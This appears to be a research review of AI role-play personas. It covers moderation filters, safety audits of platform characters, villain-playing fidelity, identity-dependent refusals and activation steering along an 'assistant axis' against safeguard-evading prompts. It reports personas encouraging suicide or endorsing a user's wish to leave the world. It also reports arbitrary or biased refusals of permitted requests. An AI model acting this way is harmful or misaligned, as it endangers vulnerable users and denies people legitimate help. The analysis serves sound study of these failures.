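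The size of all these figures depends on a broad definition of moderation. When a user called gay people a burden on society and the chatbot disagreed, the researchers counted the reply as soft moderation. Their classifier labeled 54% of replies as soft moderation, while Gemini and ChatGPT, used as judges, labeled about 16% and 17% that way. A persona that argues with a bigot would count as moderated under the researchers' standard but might not under the LLM judges'.

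### Missed harm and wrongful removal

Proebsting and colleagues deliberately counted only wrongful flags. A filter can score better on that measure by flagging less, even if it lets abuse through. The people harmed by wrongful removals may also be the targets of the missed abuse. In September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down a faked video of a British politician, which Meta had left up. *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (Oversight Board, 2026) explains that the video contained hate speech against refugees. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar order over a fake of a Muslim campaigner.

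A filter can also miss abuse that its training examples don't cover. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) suggests that a system trained only on examples of men harassing women, or the reverse, may fail to recognise harassment among LGBT people. In *Shaheed* (2024), the advocacy group CyberWell warned that the new, looser policy would let posts that promote terrorism stay up. Meta's test is some evidence against this, but it is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check it.

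In the Queensland figures, Llama caught 210 more hateful posts but wrongly flagged 310 more acceptable ones when switched to the left-libertarian personas. The switch is worthwhile only if missing a hateful post is at least 1.5 times as bad as flagging an acceptable one (310 / 210 ≈ 1.5). Audits cannot determine how bad one error is relative to the other, and the answer may differ by kind of harm.

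One of the acceptable texts that OpenAI's filter flagged urged someone to see a doctor about a wound and told them that "No life is unfixable". Few people would object to a high number for self-harm, given the deaths and injuries alleged in the cases against Character.AI, but a filter strict enough to stop every persona that romanticises suicide might also block one that talks a user out of it.

### From passages to characters

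These audits test passages that mention an identity, but an AI persona speaks as someone with that identity. A news story about a medium and a chatbot that claims to be one may contain the same words, but only the chatbot can tell a widow that her dead husband wants her to send money. Even a filter that never wrongly flagged text about mediums could miss this kind of harm if it checked one message at a time. For example, a persona may spend weeks discouraging a teenager from seeing friends without sending any single message that looks alarming.

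Small errors can also add up over a conversation. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 3% of ordinary messages and that a platform removes any character with a single flag. If the errors were independent, a harmless character would have a 78% chance of removal after 50 messages (1 − 0.97^50). OpenAI's filter flagged one in seven longer texts about non-Christian religions, and at that rate a character would face about the same risk after ten messages. Real errors cluster, because a character who keeps mentioning spirits may set off the filter repeatedly while another never does. A platform might also wait for several flags or send the character to a human moderator. The audits don't account for any of this, so their ratios could understate or overstate how unequally a platform removes characters.

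## Measurements of characters on AI platforms

Measuring how AI personas behave, rather than how a filter treats text about them, requires talking to them. Wei and colleagues put 160,000 questions to 3,200 characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI and JanitorAI. They chose 100 popular characters from each platform and 100 others at random from its default listing, with roughly equal numbers of male and female characters.

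The questions came from SALAD-Bench, a public set of prompts that test whether chatbots give harmful answers. The researchers used 5,000 of its harder questions, in 16 categories such as fraud, defamation and illegal activities. On each platform, they divided the questions at random among the popular characters, 50 each, and then did the same for the randomly selected characters. They asked each question in a new chat, twice in a row because some characters open with a fixed reply whatever the user says.

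An LLM judge called MD-Judge rated each reply from 1 to 5, and replies rated 3 or higher counted as unsafe. A character's unsafety score is the share of questions it answered unsafely. Adult content did not count against characters whose platform allows them to produce it.

The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The platforms ranged from just under 39% (LoveScape) to 80% (Joyland), while every general model stayed below 25%. On questions about false beliefs and unfair portrayals of groups, the general models almost never gave unsafe answers, but the typical platform did about 60% of the time.

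The general models answered as default assistants, so the comparison can't separate the effect of playing a character from the effect of the platforms' choice of models and settings. A high score shows only that a character goes along with dangerous requests. The researchers did not test what characters do unprompted, so a fortune-teller persona that demands money from grieving users could still score low.

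### Which traits went with unsafe answers

Because platforms differ so much, a raw score partly reflects which platform hosts the character. Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted the platform's average:

normalised unsafety score = character's unsafety score − platform's unsafety score

A character that answers 70% of its questions unsafely gets −0.10 on Joyland and about +0.31 on LoveScape. Any one character's score is rough, because with 50 questions and a true rate of 65%, chance typically moves the score by about 0.07 in either direction (√(0.65 × 0.35 / 50)). But on all 16 platforms the scores differed significantly from the pattern that chance would produce, so chance doesn't fully explain the differences between characters.

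| Trait of the character | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| Sex worker, villain, criminal group member or adult content creator | above 0.15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about 0.13 |
| Enemy of the user | 0.082 |
| Dislikes the user | 0.05 |
| Overweight | 0.048 |
| Tall | 0.030 |
| Strong | 0.024 |
| Likes the user | −0.019 |
| Victim of harm or loss | −0.03 |
| Weak | −0.083 |
| Child | −0.097 |
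| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about −0.10 |

The ten occupations with the highest scores also include maids, business leaders and the category "Not Working or Homeless". The ten lowest include doctors, teachers, bodyguards and monster hunters. The researchers describe the safer occupations as ones that people generally see as socially legitimate, which seems to apply even to jobs that involve killing, such as monster hunting. Some of these rankings may be due to chance, because a trait needed to appear in only 1% of the sample, about 32 characters, to be ranked.

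Race had no significant relationship with overall safety. It was significant in one of the 16 question categories, about what chance would produce across 16 tests. Male, female and non-binary characters did not differ significantly either. Gender mattered only because characters to which gender doesn't apply scored lower (−0.037). This is some evidence against the fear that platforms' models behave worse when they play characters of a particular race or sex. The study did not record religion or nationality, so it can't show whether a Hindu or a Nigerian character behaves differently from others.

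The platform mattered more than any of these traits. If villains score 0.15 above average on every platform, a villain on LoveScape would answer about 54% of the questions unsafely, and a humble character on Joyland about 70%.

### Why overweight characters scored higher

Overweight characters scored 0.048, meaning they gave about 2.4 more unsafe answers per 50 questions than their platform's average. Characters who dislike the user scored slightly higher. Wei and colleagues suggest that the underlying model may treat physical size as a sign of threat. Alternatively, creators may give large characters harsher personalities, which would then explain the unsafe answers.

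Adult-content settings could also produce the pattern. Nine of the platforms host both characters that are allowed to produce adult content and characters that are not. The adult-content characters scored higher on all nine, and significantly higher on five. The normalised score removes differences between platforms but not this difference within them. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of the two types, with average scores of 0.70 for adult-content characters and 0.60 for the others. The platform average is 0.65, so an adult-content character has an expected normalised score of +0.05 before its other traits are considered, and any group made up mostly of such characters will look unsafe. This probably explains part of the score for sex workers and may explain part of the low score for children, since platforms never allow child characters to produce adult content.

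MD-Judge is another possible source of error. The researchers did not report its errors for each type of character. If it tends to mistake rudeness for danger, cruel characters will be rated more dangerous than their conduct warrants.

Chance could also be the explanation, because the researchers tested all body types together. Their significant result means that body types differ somewhere, perhaps only because weak characters scored so low. A better test would take one character's profile, change only the description of its body and ask the same questions again. If the larger version gave more unsafe answers, the model's stereotype would be the likely cause.

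### What the trait labels can support

Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the traits from each character's name, tags, description and opening scene. It was not given the character's answers, so an unsafe answer could not lead it to label the character a villain. But it often had to guess, because Wei and colleagues instructed it to "always infer" an age and a gender unless the concept could not apply. Their instructions on body type were also contradictory, allowing several choices in one place and requiring a single choice in another.

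The researchers compared Gemini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They also checked 100 characters themselves and agreed with Gemini's labels in 96% of cases. This is good evidence that Gemini applied the categories as they intended, but it doesn't show that people in other cultures would accept those categories, because the models and the researchers all worked from the same list of categories. A language model drafted the list from earlier studies and from books on fiction and character-writing, and the researchers revised it until they were satisfied.

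The list contains some debatable norms. It sorts personality traits into positive, negative and neutral, and it classes "Fatalistic", the belief that all events are predetermined, as negative. A persona that predicts people's fates from their time of birth nearly fits that definition. The list also treats "God or Goddess" as an occupation under "Royal and Magical", next to "Mythical Creature", so a persona of Krishna would share a category with an invented dragon. Annotators could agree perfectly on both labels even if a Hindu user would reject the one given to Krishna.

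The 96% figure also combines all the traits, so easy labels such as gender could hide disagreement about which characters are "Unscrupulous" or "Aloof". To establish cultural validity, researchers would also have to ask people in several countries which categories were missing.

### Predicting which characters are unsafe

Besides these labels, the classifiers that Wei and colleagues trained took in whether a character was popular and whether it could produce adult content. The best of six methods reached an F1-score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged characters that belong in the unsafe group, with recall, the share of that group that the classifier flags:

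F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers called a character "unsafer" if its score was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and "safer" if it was below the mean. They left out the characters in between, for which they considered either label acceptable. They note that counting both answers as correct would have inflated the result. But leaving these characters out makes the task easier than a platform's, because a platform has to decide about them too.

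The labels "safer" and "unsafer" are relative to each platform. A "safer" character on Joyland could answer 75% of its questions unsafely, and some characters would count as "unsafer" even on a platform where almost every answer was harmless.

The researchers measured how much each trait mattered by shuffling it among the characters, one trait at a time, and recording how much worse the classifier performed. The top six traits for overall safety are audacious, manipulative, young adult, aloof, overweight and popular. "European" and "Female" are among the top twelve, although neither race nor being male or female had a clear relationship with safety on its own. "African" is among the top six traits for predicting answers that spread false beliefs.

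Shuffling does not show whether a trait made a flag more or less likely. The result for "African" may also be noise, because the best classifier for false beliefs scored only 0.66. Characters answered an average of about three questions per category, which is very little to learn from. Still, a platform that adopted these classifiers would use race to help decide which characters carry a warning.

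### How many characters a platform would wrongly flag

The number of false alarms depends on the mix of characters in the test set. The researchers set aside a fifth of the characters for testing, then discarded some "safer" ones to balance the two groups "during training". Steps in that order would leave more "safer" characters than "unsafer" ones in the test set. The researchers do not report its exact composition or separate figures for precision and recall.

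On a platform with 1,000 characters whose scores follow a bell curve, about 160 would be "unsafer", 500 "safer" and 340 in between. If the classifier's precision and recall were both 0.81, it would catch about 130 of the 160. If the test set was balanced, the false positive rate was 19%, or 95 false alarms among the 500 "safer" characters. If the test set had the natural mix, the rate was about 6%, or 30 false alarms. The study gives no figure for the middle group, so the table assumes that the classifier flags half of them.

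| Group | Characters | Flagged, if the test set was balanced | Flagged, if it had the natural mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafer" | 160 | 130 | 130 |
| In between | 340 | 170 | 170 |
| "Safer" | 500 | 95 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 395 | 330 |

In either case, only 33% to 39% of the warnings would go to characters that the classifier was meant to find.

The classifier might also wrongly flag characters with some traits more often than others. Suppose 20 of the 500 "safer" characters are overweight, and the classifier flags eight of them and 87 of the other 480. The false positive rate would be 40% for overweight characters and 18% for the rest, yet the F1-score would be the same as if the 95 errors were spread evenly. Wei and colleagues do not report errors by trait.

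### Warnings based on body size

The best argument for using traits is speed, since a classifier needs no conversations. But the platform can question its characters directly, as the researchers did from outside. Fifty questions give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and 200 would halve it. The estimate is imprecise, but it measures the character's own conduct. Body size predicts a difference of about five points on average and is a poor guide to any one character.

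A platform could use the classifier to decide which characters to test first and base its warnings on the tests alone. It could also remove body size from the classifier and measure the loss in accuracy. The published chart doesn't show this loss because its results are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The loss might be small, since platforms also hold each character's full definition, which outsiders usually can't see. Wei and colleagues note in their conference slides that this text might improve the predictions.

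If a tool that advises creators counts "overweight" as a risk, a creator can lower a character's predicted risk by making the character thin. If body size correlates with risk because overweight characters tend to have harsh personalities, the thin character will behave as badly as before. If the correlation exists because the model stereotypes overweight people, the thin character may behave better, but the platform should correct the model instead of discouraging fat characters.

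### Warnings instead of removal

Wei and colleagues do not want platforms to eliminate every unsafe conversation. They argue that fiction with only inoffensive characters would lack depth, and they would rather give users the information to choose for themselves.

Slides by Wei and colleagues imagine a user telling Asuka, a sharp-tongued anime character, that they feel suicidal. A strictly trained model drops the role and recites a refusal. A strict filter blocks the content, and the confused user cancels their subscription. With neither safeguard, Asuka insults the user and encourages suicide, which they consider true to the character but potentially very dangerous. They propose documenting each character's safety and letting users select the "safety level" they want.

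The example is a poor fit for that answer, because a setting someone chose on a good day will not protect them in a crisis. It also omits a reply in which Asuka stays gruff but tells the user to call someone. The study offers some support for this possibility, because two of Meta's Llama models answered most of the questions safely, and outright refusals made up less than a tenth of each model's safe answers.

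Warnings make more sense for crude or frightening characters that adults choose as entertainment, but even there the evidence for them is weak. The researchers cite a finding that generic trigger warnings may not reduce distress and can increase anxiety beforehand. They expect specific warnings to be more useful but did not test any.

Filters also depend on platforms enforcing their own categories. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to 46% of questions about it. Platforms may have little incentive to improve, since popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and significantly less safe on eight.

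A mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken removal, because users can still talk to the character. But if a platform hides flagged characters from search by default, few users will find them.

### What platforms' written rules allow

Platforms' rules for characters mostly govern what creators publish, not how the model answers. JanitorAI's *Violence* guideline requires creators to label permitted fictional criminals "Dead Dove", a tag for characters that contain exactly the dark themes they advertise. According to JanitorAI's *Dead Dove and Content Warnings*, moderators correct missing tags and remove a character only for repeated or malicious misuse. This approach is close to what Wei and colleagues recommend, except that the tag describes the character's themes rather than predicting its conduct from its body or job.

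AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines* set age ratings for scenarios. They rate the supervillain Thanos as suitable for teenagers, and friendly vampires and mischievous spirits as suitable for everyone. But any mention of a succubus, a demon that seduces people, makes a scenario "Mature" (17 and above), on the grounds that succubi are "sexual beings by nature". A succubus therefore gets this rating however it behaves, while a vampire's rating depends on its conduct. Polyamory also triggers the "Mature" rating, in the same list as severe emotional abuse, while a story about an unmarried couple living together can be rated "Teen". A player from a country where polygamous marriage is legal might find it odd that a story about an ordinary family there would be rated "Mature".

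Character.AI relies more on removal. It bans the promotion or depiction of real-world violence and extremism but allows fictional stories in those genres, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content*. The company says it proactively removes characters that break its terms, partly with blocklists, according to TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI*. Blocklists are a crude tool for this because a villain's profile and a victim's may contain the same forbidden words.

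*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that China's final measures took effect on July 15 and aim to protect national security, public interests and users' rights.

JanitorAI and AI Dungeon both make an exception for fantasy in their rules on bigotry. JanitorAI allows orcs to discriminate against elves, and AI Dungeon allows dwarves to loathe elves. The hateful content clause in Character.AI's guidelines, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, has no such exception. The exception works only if the fantasy group doesn't stand for a real one, and members of a real group may notice a resemblance before a moderator does.

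JanitorAI also permits a gay character with internalised homophobia but bans a "racist uncle" created as a joke. Characters may use a slur if they belong to the group it targets, or if the story explores prejudice without promoting it. It is reasonable to consider identity here, because a slur can mean something different when a member of the group uses it, but moderators then have to decide who belongs to the group.

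The rules on real villains depend heavily on dates. JanitorAI's *Real Life Tragedies* bans all real dictators, "past or present", yet it permits Julius Caesar, who held the title of dictator. It also permits Napoleon and Genghis Khan, on the grounds that wars before the First World War have less relevance today and less potential for harm. Users may disagree about which wars still matter. European armies conquered most of Africa before 1914, so the rule, read literally, allows a persona of a general who led one of those campaigns, as long as it doesn't glorify atrocities. A user in Kinshasa may still live with the consequences of a campaign that a user in Brussels may know only from history books.

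## Experiments on role-play, refusal and steering

Measurements on live platforms rarely show why a character behaves as it does, because characters who differ in one trait usually differ in others too. Experimenters avoid this by changing one thing at a time, such as a character's morals or a user's stated age. They have studied how faithfully models play villains, which requests models refuse, and what happens inside a model when it leaves its usual assistant role.

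### Playing villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. The characters came from a larger collection, Moral RolePlay, in which villains are rare.

| Level | Description | Share of the full collection | Average fidelity |
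|---|---|---|---|
| Paragon | Virtuous and altruistic, such as Jean Valjean | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Means well but has faults or uses doubtful methods | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoist | Puts their own interests first, without necessarily being malevolent | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villain | Sets out to harm others, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Fidelity here means staying in character. An LLM judge looked for lapses and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5, and the researchers then calculated a score:

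S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severities, M is the severity of the worst lapse, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for longer parts, which give a model more chances to slip.

One of the villains is Maeve, a scheming fairy queen. When Claude Opus 4.1 played her, the judge deducted 5 points because she gave away a vital secret and 3 because she snarled. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, lost 4 points for one reckless provocation. If she speaks six times, the scores are:

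Claude Opus 4.1: 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4

GLM-4.6: 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5

Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced manipulation with open aggression. In one case, Claude turned a battle of wits into a shouting match. This makes the story worse for a user who asked for a scheming character, and an openly aggressive character is not obviously safer.

The overall drop from 3.21 to 2.62 is modest on this scale. One extra lapse of severity 1 lowers the score by at least half a point, so models made roughly one more minor lapse per villain than per paragon. The length bonus could explain the whole gap, since four fewer speeches would lower the score by 0.6 points and the researchers do not report how much the characters at each level spoke.

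Most of the drop (0.43) came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, with only another 0.09 between egoists and villains. Selfishness was apparently the main difficulty, and malice added little to it.

Yi and colleagues attribute models' difficulty playing villains to safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. Portrayals of deceitful and selfish villains did receive high average penalties (3.54 and 3.52). But the average was higher for loyal villains (3.74), and even loyal paragons (3.43) drew larger penalties than cruel villains (3.33). Safety training doesn't obviously discourage loyalty, so something else must also make characters hard to play.

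The ranking of models doesn't settle the cause either, because the researchers had no measure of how much safety training each model had received. They link Claude Opus 4.1's rank of 16th out of 18 at playing villains to the Claude models' strong safety training. But with step-by-step reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.75 between paragons and villains, and Grok 4 Fast's fell by almost as much (0.72).

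### Evidence from newer models

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, provide better evidence on the cause. They tested five openly available models on 211 characters, about half of them invented for the study. In scenes with three characters, every model scored lower when most of the cast was immoral, with DeepSeek-v3.2 falling from 44.8 points to 35.6. Whether a character came from a famous work made little difference.

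They also compared a model before and after training to align it with human preferences. Its fidelity to moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, while its fidelity to immoral ones fell by almost half, from 13.4 to 7.0. This supports Yi and colleagues' explanation, although one comparison cannot show that every company's training has the same effect.

In another test, Jun and colleagues rewrote the characters' profiles to reverse their morals. Making moral characters immoral lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 22.2 points, but making immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.5. If morality were the only influence, the two changes should be about equal. Rewriting a profile probably also makes it less coherent, which lowers the score in both cases. On that assumption, morality accounts for about 12.8 points ((22.2 + 3.5) / 2) and lost coherence for about 9.4. The same calculation for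 DeepSeek-v3.2 gives 10.8 and 9.1. Morality still has an effect, but it is only about half the size of the 22.2-point drop.

The scoring may explain part of the gap in the team's other test, a set of single interviews. One of the test's five measures is "toxicity control", so a model could lose marks for playing a villain convincingly.

The gap may have changed since these studies, because neither included the models that lead the field in late 2026.

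### Who decided that the characters were immoral

Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the moral levels in Moral RolePlay, and Yi and colleagues report no human check of them. Gemini also wrote the lists of traits that the judge used to assess each performance. It was itself one of the models tested, so it role-played from its own lists, and it had the second-highest average score. Jun and colleagues used GPT-4o both to sort the characters and to judge the performances, although human raters found the same trend.

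The largest drop occurs where cultures are likely to disagree about how to classify a character. The researchers define egoists as characters who put their own interests "above all else". A daughter who marries against her parents' wishes may seem flawed but good to one reader and selfish to another. A believer may see a fortune-teller who charges for readings as a professional, while a sceptic may see a manipulator. Even human annotators with similar backgrounds often disagree about who a political meme portrays as the villain, but Gemini had to choose one level for every character.

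A few misplaced characters probably did not create the drop. Suppose that 40 of the 200 egoists are contested and that models play them as well as flawed-but-good characters, at 3.14. The other 160 must then average 2.60, so moving the 40 out would make the drop larger. It would be more worrying if models played contested characters badly because they were trained to treat such characters as manipulators. An average over all 200 egoists would hide this.

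Annotators in several countries could assign the levels independently, and researchers could then compare fidelity for the characters on whom the annotators disagree. Experimenters could also use the rewriting method to change only a character's religion. Jun and colleagues found that reversing a single field, the character's motivations or values, produced about half the effect of a full rewrite, so the method can detect the effects of small edits.

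*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) hints at what models consider villainous. GPT-5.4 wrote eight "toxic personas" for the study, including a "fanatical purity preacher" who punishes people seen as impure. The punishment is harmful conduct, but the model chose a religious figure to carry it out. Models playing the eight personas scored low on care and fairness, even where they scored the maximum for loyalty, authority or purity.

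On the other hand, Old Whateley, a sorcerer in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, was one of the villains that models played best in Moral RolePlay, with a penalty of 1.11. Occult practices alone evidently don't stop models from playing a character convincingly.

### Refusals that depend on the persona

A model may also refuse to play a role, or refuse a request after it has begun playing one. Its decision may depend on the identity of the persona, the user or the group that the request concerns. For example, if a Hindu user asks for a Catholic priest persona who tells jokes about atheists, the model could refuse because of any of these three identities.

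Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, told seven models, including GPT-4, to be one of 162 personas, such as "gay person" or "dentist". They asked the models questions from five test sets covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, social bias, personal attitudes and offensive tweets. They also tested 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant" to show how much refusals vary with wording alone.

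Some refusals were arbitrary. Gemma-7b refused 28.7% of questions when playing a "black person" but 3.0% when playing an "african-american person". On the attitude questions, GPT-4 refused 23% of the time when playing Rosa Luxemburg, a socialist revolutionary, and 98% of the time when playing Jörg Haider, an Austrian far-right politician. GPT-4's stated reason was that it could not answer as a real person, which applied equally to both.

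"Black person" was the most refused racial persona in five of the seven models. Its refusal rate averaged 9.0% across all seven, compared with 4.3% for "white person", the next highest. Gemma-7b's erratic result inflates the 9.0% average, which falls to 5.7% without that model. "Straight person" was the least refused sexuality in six of the seven.

A model that declines to give a black person's opinions may be avoiding a caricature, which is defensible, but that reason doesn't apply to a chemistry question. Luz de Araujo and Roth also found that models often refused the fascist persona (10.5%), which they consider arguably desirable because the persona could lead to harmful answers.

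The personas in the same experiment also differed in the answers they gave. On the questions about common misconceptions, "person of atheism belief" was more accurate than every religious persona. Some of these questions concern superstitions, so a model playing a believer may give answers it would otherwise reject. A platform that tested its characters for accuracy could therefore rate religious personas as less reliable because of how the model portrays believers.

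All these figures are now history. The models date from early 2024 or before, and companies have replaced them several times since.

### Refusals that depend on the user

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) had different simulated users introduce themselves to GPT-3.5 and then make a sensitive request. Some asked for help with a political argument, and others asked for information that OpenAI's terms restricted.

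| Request | Refused to conservative users | Refused to liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal argument | 68% | 40% |

The researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused some of the time, so identity probably matters less in ordinary use. But the model treated users differently even when they didn't state their politics. It treated a fan of an American football team more like a conservative if the team's real supporters leaned conservative (a correlation of 0.42). Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers were refused more often than fans of any other team, for no apparent reason.

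Young, female and Asian-American users were refused more often when they asked for restricted information. This evidence is weaker, because ChatGPT wrote only five introductions for each group, and two sets written for the same race could get significantly different results on these requests. Some of the differences may also be reasonable, since a chatbot has good reason to tell a 14-year-old less about drugs than it tells a 60-year-old.

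These results raise the possibility that two users ask for the same fortune-teller persona and only one gets it. A researcher could test this on current models by sending the same request after different user introductions. The introductions should cover countries besides the United States, since Li, Chen and Saphra used American political terms, racial categories and sports teams.

### Refusals that depend on the target

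Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the group targeted in hostile requests. They collected 800 requests, such as one for a dialogue in which employers deny jobs to members of a group, and inserted each of 41 group names into every request. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

The models refused most often when the targets were Mexicans, Jews, Muslims or transgender people. They refused least often when the targets were Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women or Taoists. For GPT-4o, however, the differences by gender were not statistically significant.

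A refusal here protects the group, so a low rate is the disadvantage. Nationality made a significant difference in every model, but a modest one. Cramér's V measures the strength of such a link, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The researchers' chi-square statistic for GPT-4o is 944, and the test covered 16,800 prompts (21 nationalities × 800) and three kinds of response:

V = √(944 / (16,800 × 2)) = 0.17

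The corresponding figure for Llama is 0.23. The counts behind these values are more reliable for outright refusals than for the other responses. The automatic labels closely matched human annotators' labels for outright refusals (an F1-score of 0.98), but not for partial refusals or full compliance (about 0.55 each).

Khorramrouz and Levy did not investigate why Taoists received so little protection. Developers may train models mostly on attacks they have seen or expect, and an American company may expect few attacks on Taoists. That would fit moral panic theory, which predicts that groups with few defenders fare worst. But the models also gave Christians little protection, and Christians have plenty of defenders in the United States. Companies may simply guard more carefully against antisemitism and hostility to Muslims because they see more of both.

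A model could refuse to play a Taoist priest, treat Taoist users like everyone else, and readily write insults about Taoists. An audit of only one of these behaviours would miss the other two.

### How researchers found the assistant axis

Developers can also restrict personas by changing a model's internal state while it writes, which researchers call steering. That state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to behaviour.

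To map personas in this way, Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the answers in which it had taken on the role. This average, called a role vector, represents the role as a single point.

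The researchers then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The default assistant lay almost at one end of the first direction. The table shows the roles at the two ends for each model.

| Model | Far from the assistant | Near the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster |
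| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |

Lu and colleagues defined the "assistant axis" as the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. This axis points in nearly the same direction as the first component. Pushing a model along it, away from the assistant, made the model more willing to claim a human life story. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose.

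To keep models close to the assistant, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, h·v is the current position along it, and τ is the minimum position. In this example, v has length 1 and τ is 3. If the position is 5, h·v − τ is 2, and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 1, h·v − τ is −2, and the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v to the activation and raises the position to 3.

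This limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts designed to get past safeguards. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of such prompts, so a cut of that size would still leave harmful answers to roughly a quarter to a third of them. The limit did not reduce performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

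### Does the limit penalise spiritual personas?

Prophets, hermits and exiles are far from the assistant, so the limit may seem to penalise spiritual or marginal personas. An especially suggestive example is in Gemma, where "prophet" is at the far end of the axis and "forecaster" is next to the assistant, although both predict the future. A fortune-teller would probably be nearer the prophet.

But actors, bards and romantics are also far away, and few people consider them dangerous or marginal. These roles may have little in common beyond a theatrical way of speaking. A language model also helped produce the list of roles, and another list could have different roles at its extremes.

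Lu and colleagues also measured how well a role's distance from the assistant predicts harm. They had Qwen take on each role for one exchange, then asked it a harmful question. The correlation between distance and harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The correlation is strong enough to make the limit useful, but many harmless roles are also far from the assistant.

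The limit can still affect those harmless roles, because the formula does not include harm. Suppose a prophet persona sits at −2 on the axis and a con artist at 2. With the minimum at 3, the formula moves the prophet five units and the con artist only one, even if the prophet has never given a harmful answer.

The four performance tests don't measure how well a model plays a character, so they would not detect a decline in role-play that a user might notice. In one example, Qwen played a broker who sold inside information. With the limit in place, it still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A prophet persona might likewise keep its role and lose only its worst advice, or it might also lose its conviction and begin to add that nobody can really know the future.

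The association with secular work may begin before a company trains its assistant. Gemma's main direction was almost the same in the version without assistant training (a similarity of 0.93, where 1 is identical), and models without this training used less religious language when the researchers pushed them towards the assistant. The association probably comes from the text that the model first learned from, so a company could reproduce it without writing a rule about religion.

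There is also a good argument for applying the limit to a spirit medium persona. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from the assistant persona when simulated users confided emotional troubles. In one such conversation, Llama eventually endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With the limit, it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. A grieving widow who talks to a medium persona every night may need this protection.

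Lu and colleagues' main experiments did not compare the limit's effects on personas from different religions or cultures. A direct test would give a model pairs of roles that do the same job, such as an astrologer and a financial forecaster, and apply the limit to both. People familiar with each role would rate how faithfully the model played it, and separate annotators would record harmful advice. If the limit reduced fidelity more for the astrologer than for the forecaster, but did not reduce harmful advice more, it would be penalising the astrologer's identity.

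### What a persona keeps from the assistant

Distance along one axis may also exaggerate how different a persona is from the assistant. In *Many Are My Names* (August 2026), Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues examined the components of personas in a small model, Gemma-3-4B. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They compared the default assistant with four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and with characters in stories that the model wrote.

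The four personas kept many of the assistant's features. One feature, which leads the model to validate and comfort the user, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and every persona. Another, which represents the model's identity as Gemma, was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the persona. Story characters mostly lacked these features. A third feature, which seemed to mark immersion in a role, was active in 4% of the assistant's samples, 45% of the teacher's, at least 97% of the other three personas' samples, and all the stories.

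The researchers confirmed their main findings on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. But they used only English, chose no religious or villainous personas, and did not test whether any persona was dangerous. The low figure for the teacher suggests that some occupations need less immersion because they already resemble the assistant, but it doesn't show whether a priest or a medium would need more.

The comforting feature could help explain why models play egoists poorly. A model that reassures everyone else in the scene will not be convincing as a selfish character, and the problem may have little to do with safety training against selfishness. Researchers could test this by having a model play an egoist in conversation and then write the same egoist into a story. If the portrayal were more faithful in the story, and the comforting feature were active only in the conversation, the assistant's habits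 would be the likely cause.

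## Who should decide when values differ

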